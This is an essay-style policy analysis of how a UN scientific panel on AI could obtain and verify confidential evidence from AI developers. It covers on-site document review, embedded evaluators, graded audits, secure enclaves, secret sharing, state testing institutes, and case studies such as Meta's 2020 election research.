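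The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not asked for access either. In its July 2026 report, it noted that outsiders can check some methods of detecting dishonesty inside closed models only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. It also called for regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, perhaps at the UN. Its listed next steps include thematic briefs and input from governments, but no request to companies.

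According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), an automatic transcript of the panel's June briefing to the General Assembly, Uruguay asked on behalf of the developing countries how to address barriers from intellectual property and limited access to data. The question was mainly about sharing technology, and neither co-chair answered it at the meeting. Maria Ressa described the panel's confidentiality arrangements, including strict limits on who can attend its meetings and see its documents, but she did not mention any rules for handling a company's secrets.

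| Proposal | What companies would share | Who would see it | Stated duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues | Detailed information, not specified | The panel | The panel must protect intellectual property |
| Pouget and colleagues | Test results, deployment statistics, observed impacts | An intermediary; the panel and perhaps the public would see a filtered version | Guidelines on use; perhaps legal reporting requirements |
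| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Whatever they choose | Not stated | None for confidential data |
| Morse and colleagues | Advice and comments on drafts | The panel's experts | None for confidential data |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Deeper access to closed models | Trusted evaluators | None stated |

### A few members reading documents on site

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Nobody seems to have worked out a version of this for the UN panel. In one possible version, the panel would choose perhaps five members with no ties to any developer. Before the visit, the panel and the company would agree in writing which files the members could read, which notes they could take away and what they could publish. The members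 would read test logs, incident reports and drafts of the system card, and interview the staff who wrote them. They would then write a short finding. The company could remove trade secrets from it but could not change the conclusion.

This design is best suited to finding results that a company left out. Five people with the full list of test runs could quickly see whether a published score was typical or the best of fifty runs.

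A cleared subgroup would fit badly with how the panel works. Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that all members can read every working group's drafts and attend its meetings, and that each member signs off on the whole report. The subgroup would need an exception to the access rule, and the other 35 members would have to endorse a finding without seeing the evidence for it. They could record their dissent but would have little basis for it.

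Choosing the five would also be difficult. At the same briefing, the European Union said many members have affiliations with major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. A developer would be very unlikely to show its training methods to a competitor's employee. Nationality could rule out others. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

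### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own safety staff. They could query internal models, watch the monitoring systems, read incident reports and talk to employees. If they asked for anything more, the company would have to provide it or explain why not. Ideally they would stay permanently, because a company's models and safeguards change from month to month.

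The two pilots show why the terms of access matter. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Permanent evaluators would at least know the company's systems before something went wrong.

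Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These are promises by chief executives, so they may not outlast a change of leadership or a bad year for the company.

Members of the UN panel could not do this work themselves. They have other jobs, and most already attended two or three panel meetings a week while they wrote the first report. The panel could instead read the evaluators' quarterly reports and send the evaluators questions. That would require a change to the proposal, under which evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government, but not to an international panel.

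### Audits with a stated level of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, because the word "audit" does not tell readers how thoroughly outsiders examined a developer. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including its governance records and how it divides its computing power. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, soon, for the leading companies.

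An assessment could quote the audit's level next to the finding, as it might quote a margin of error. The level measures only how sure the auditors are, so a second-level audit could conclude with considerable confidence that a company's safeguards were poor. The audit should also have an expiry date, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

Under the proposal, the full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. A panel that wanted more than the public version would have to ask to receive the full report. It would also have to ask who paid the auditors. Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, so the proposal calls for other ways of paying them and a separate body to supervise them, similar to the one that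 oversees financial auditors in the United States.

### Computers that keep both sides' secrets

An ordinary test requires one side to trust the other, because a developer running the model may see the tester's questions, and a tester running it could copy the model. A secure enclave could avoid both problems because it is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read.

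The developer and the tester would first inspect the testing program and agree on what it may reveal, such as one score and the number of runs. The processor would then issue a signed statement identifying the program it was running. Once both sides had checked the statement, the developer would send the encrypted model and the tester the encrypted questions. The enclave would decrypt them, run the test, release the score and delete everything else. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and a public set of biology questions as harmless substitutes.

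The enclave can be breached. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The machine should therefore be in a building that neither side controls. The developer could also load a weaker model than the one it uses. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each model would let the enclave check which one it had received, but the tester would still have to trust that the developer's customers or staff use the model with that fingerprint.

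An enclave is useful only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. A panel could use one to repeat a secret virology test, but not to discover that a company had ignored an employee's warning.

### Totals without the individual figures

To answer questions such as how many incidents occurred across the industry, a panel needs only a total. An intermediary could collect each company's figure and publish the total, as an accounting firm did for the makers of CFCs, but the companies would have to trust it. A method called secret sharing would let them produce the total without trusting an intermediary.

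Suppose three developers had 12, 30 and 5 serious incidents. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| Developer | Incidents | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | −65 | 37 |
| B | 30 | −18 | 21 | 27 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 50 | −54 |
| Total | 47 | 31 | 6 | 10 |

Each developer adds the pieces it holds and publishes the result. The three results, 31, 6 and 10, add up to 47, the true total. Developer A has seen one piece of B's number and one piece of C's, but it learns nothing about either company's figure from them. (A real system would draw the pieces from a much larger range.) If A and B worked together, though, they could subtract their own figures from the total and learn C's.

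The method protects each company's figure but doesn't ensure that the figure is honest. Developer C could enter zero and nobody would know. An auditor would therefore have to compare some entries with the companies' records, and the companies would need a common definition of an incident. Even so, a panel could publish the result without asking readers to accept secret evidence from its members, and no government would learn how a weapon or a model works. This design probably requires less of companies than any of the others.

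### State testing institutes and their agreements

The simplest option is for the panel to rely on people who already have access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it examine major new models before and after release. The announcement summarised the agreements but did not include their text. The British government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is public. It provides for sharing more technical information with the UK AI Security Institute, but it is not legally binding. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK institute for joint research.

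Voluntary agreements have worked unevenly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies that had promised at Bletchley five months earlier to allow testing before release had not yet done so. Access has since improved, as the British institute's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show. But the institute said early on that it would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and it cannot give an international panel information it has promised a company to keep secret.

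The panel could still send an institute a draft and ask only whether any sentence conflicts with what the institute's staff know. If the answer was yes, the panel would know to check the draft again, but it would not learn a score or even the name of a model. Developers would have to allow this in their agreements, and the institute would need to word its answers carefully, because repeated questions about slightly different sentences could gradually reveal confidential information.

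Several proposals would connect the institutes with the panel more formally. Morse and colleagues wanted the British institute to help lead the panel's working group on capabilities and risks. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* suggests linking the panel with the international network of institutes, so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure. The network's small membership is a problem for a UN body. Pouget and colleagues considered it weak on global inclusion because its members were mainly rich, friendly countries and it was unclear whether China would ever join. At the June briefing, Morocco complained that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that build it, and under this arrangement many governments would have to learn about it from the British and Americans.

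### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Two sets of discoveries announced within a week show the value of different kinds of confirmation. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods publicly.

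A program called Lean can check the lattice proofs line by line, so readers can verify them without trusting Anthropic or the model. Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people must judge whether it affects the security of anyone's bank account. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, read the papers and found that the attack does not break the new US standards, though they expect the attack to improve. The US standards agency reached the same conclusion about its standards. An international panel could cite the proofs and both assessments.

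The best confirmation of the withheld findings comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After a briefing from the US government, it said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to the news site The Record. This is much stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency employs excellent cryptographers and would be embarrassed if the claim proved false. But the public doesn't know whether its staff worked through the mathematics or relied on the briefing. The two companies and two governments also aren't four independent sources, since the companies told the US government, which then told Britain.

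A panel could accurately report that British officials consider the discovery valid, but it could not confirm this itself or tell readers how serious the discovery is. Unfortunately, the discovery is more urgent than the published lattice attack, even though there is less public evidence for it. The US National Security Agency had just told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer codes, whereas the lattice attack gave nobody a reason to abandon the new standards.

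Cryptographers have ways to confirm a secret without revealing all of it. Outsiders could create a new puzzle that should be impossible to solve, and the companies could return the answer without explaining their method. Researchers have shown that someone can prove they have a valid Lean proof without showing it, at least for fairly short proofs. Both methods would reveal which algorithm is weak, which the companies wanted to hide. The companies could instead publish a digital fingerprint of their papers now and the papers later. For now, that would confirm only that the papers exist, but once they were published, readers could check that nobody had changed them.

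The UN panel could send a few cryptographers to read the papers in confidence, but it is hard to imagine the US government allowing this for a flaw in codes that its own networks still use. Confidential access is least likely for the most dangerous secrets and more realistic for incident records and unpublished test scores. Those can't be confirmed by a mathematical proof, so a trusted reader's word may be the best confirmation available.

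### Meta's 2020 election studies

Social media researchers have already tried working inside a company. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let a team of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' political views. The safeguards were unusually good. The academics took no money from Meta, filed their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers' conclusions. Meta could object only on grounds such as privacy or law. But Meta paid the research costs, and only its employees could work with the raw user data.

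The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who reported on it in *Science* in 2023. Wagner thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for others, describing the academics as having "independence by permission". Wagner wrote that Meta had influenced the agenda, that the academics did not understand its systems well enough to know what else to ask for, and that the company had no clear incentive to tell them.

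A later dispute supports this concern. One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of misinformation people saw. The experiment was still a fair test of the feed people used in those weeks, but it was weaker evidence about Facebook in normal times, and a reader of the original article could easily have missed the difference.

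The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would have better access than Meta's academics did, because they could look around for themselves, but they would still need the companies' permission to be there. Meta withdrew a different form of access in August 2024, when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used for years to track popular posts.

### Leaks, withdrawal and goodwill

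The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They promise to take no instructions from governments, but that won't stop a spy from copying a member's laptop. Companies and their governments will rightly worry about this. The risk depends on what the members see, since the theft of a model could be disastrous but the theft of a count of last year's incidents would be embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests precautions such as vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. A panel that asked only for totals and test records would need little that a rival state could use.

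Readers can't check secret evidence, which makes it harder to reconcile with science. For that reason, Cochrane's reviewers refused a secret contract with Roche over its Tamiflu files, and they eventually got the files without one. Brundage and colleagues argue that some details about AI should stay confidential and need expert interpretation anyway, so the alternative to a trusted reader is often no reader at all. This seems right for biological weapons tests but is less convincing for ordinary safety results, because a company could use a panel's access as an excuse not to publish them.

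As a compromise, the panel could use confidential evidence only to correct its draft. If members read a file that contradicted a reassuring sentence, they would delete or weaken it, but every remaining claim would need a public source. Readers could then check everything in the report, although they would not know what the panel had removed. Where the panel did rely on confidential evidence, it could name the people who read it, state what they were not allowed to see, and deposit the evidence under seal for release after a few years.

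The panel could also discourage companies from withdrawing by publishing a list of what it requested from each developer and what each provided. This would make refusals public without revealing the confidential information. Only a law, however, would guarantee access. Illinois now requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI law, so they can't simply end outside scrutiny after a bad report. But the law doesn't provide for sharing the auditor's private findings with an international panel.

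The most difficult problem is the panel's reliance on companies' goodwill, which can influence its reports even when everyone acts in good faith. A panel that hopes to be given access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR may well have been right to leave some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies' internal models, but readers can't judge that decision. A company that grants access can also tell customers that UN scientists have examined its records, even if they saw very little.

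Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing all financial ties, using standard contracts and requiring a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. The panel could also separate the members who negotiate access from those who write about the company. Above all, it must be able to finish its report without any one company's help. Both assessments have been able to do this so far because neither has had confidential access.
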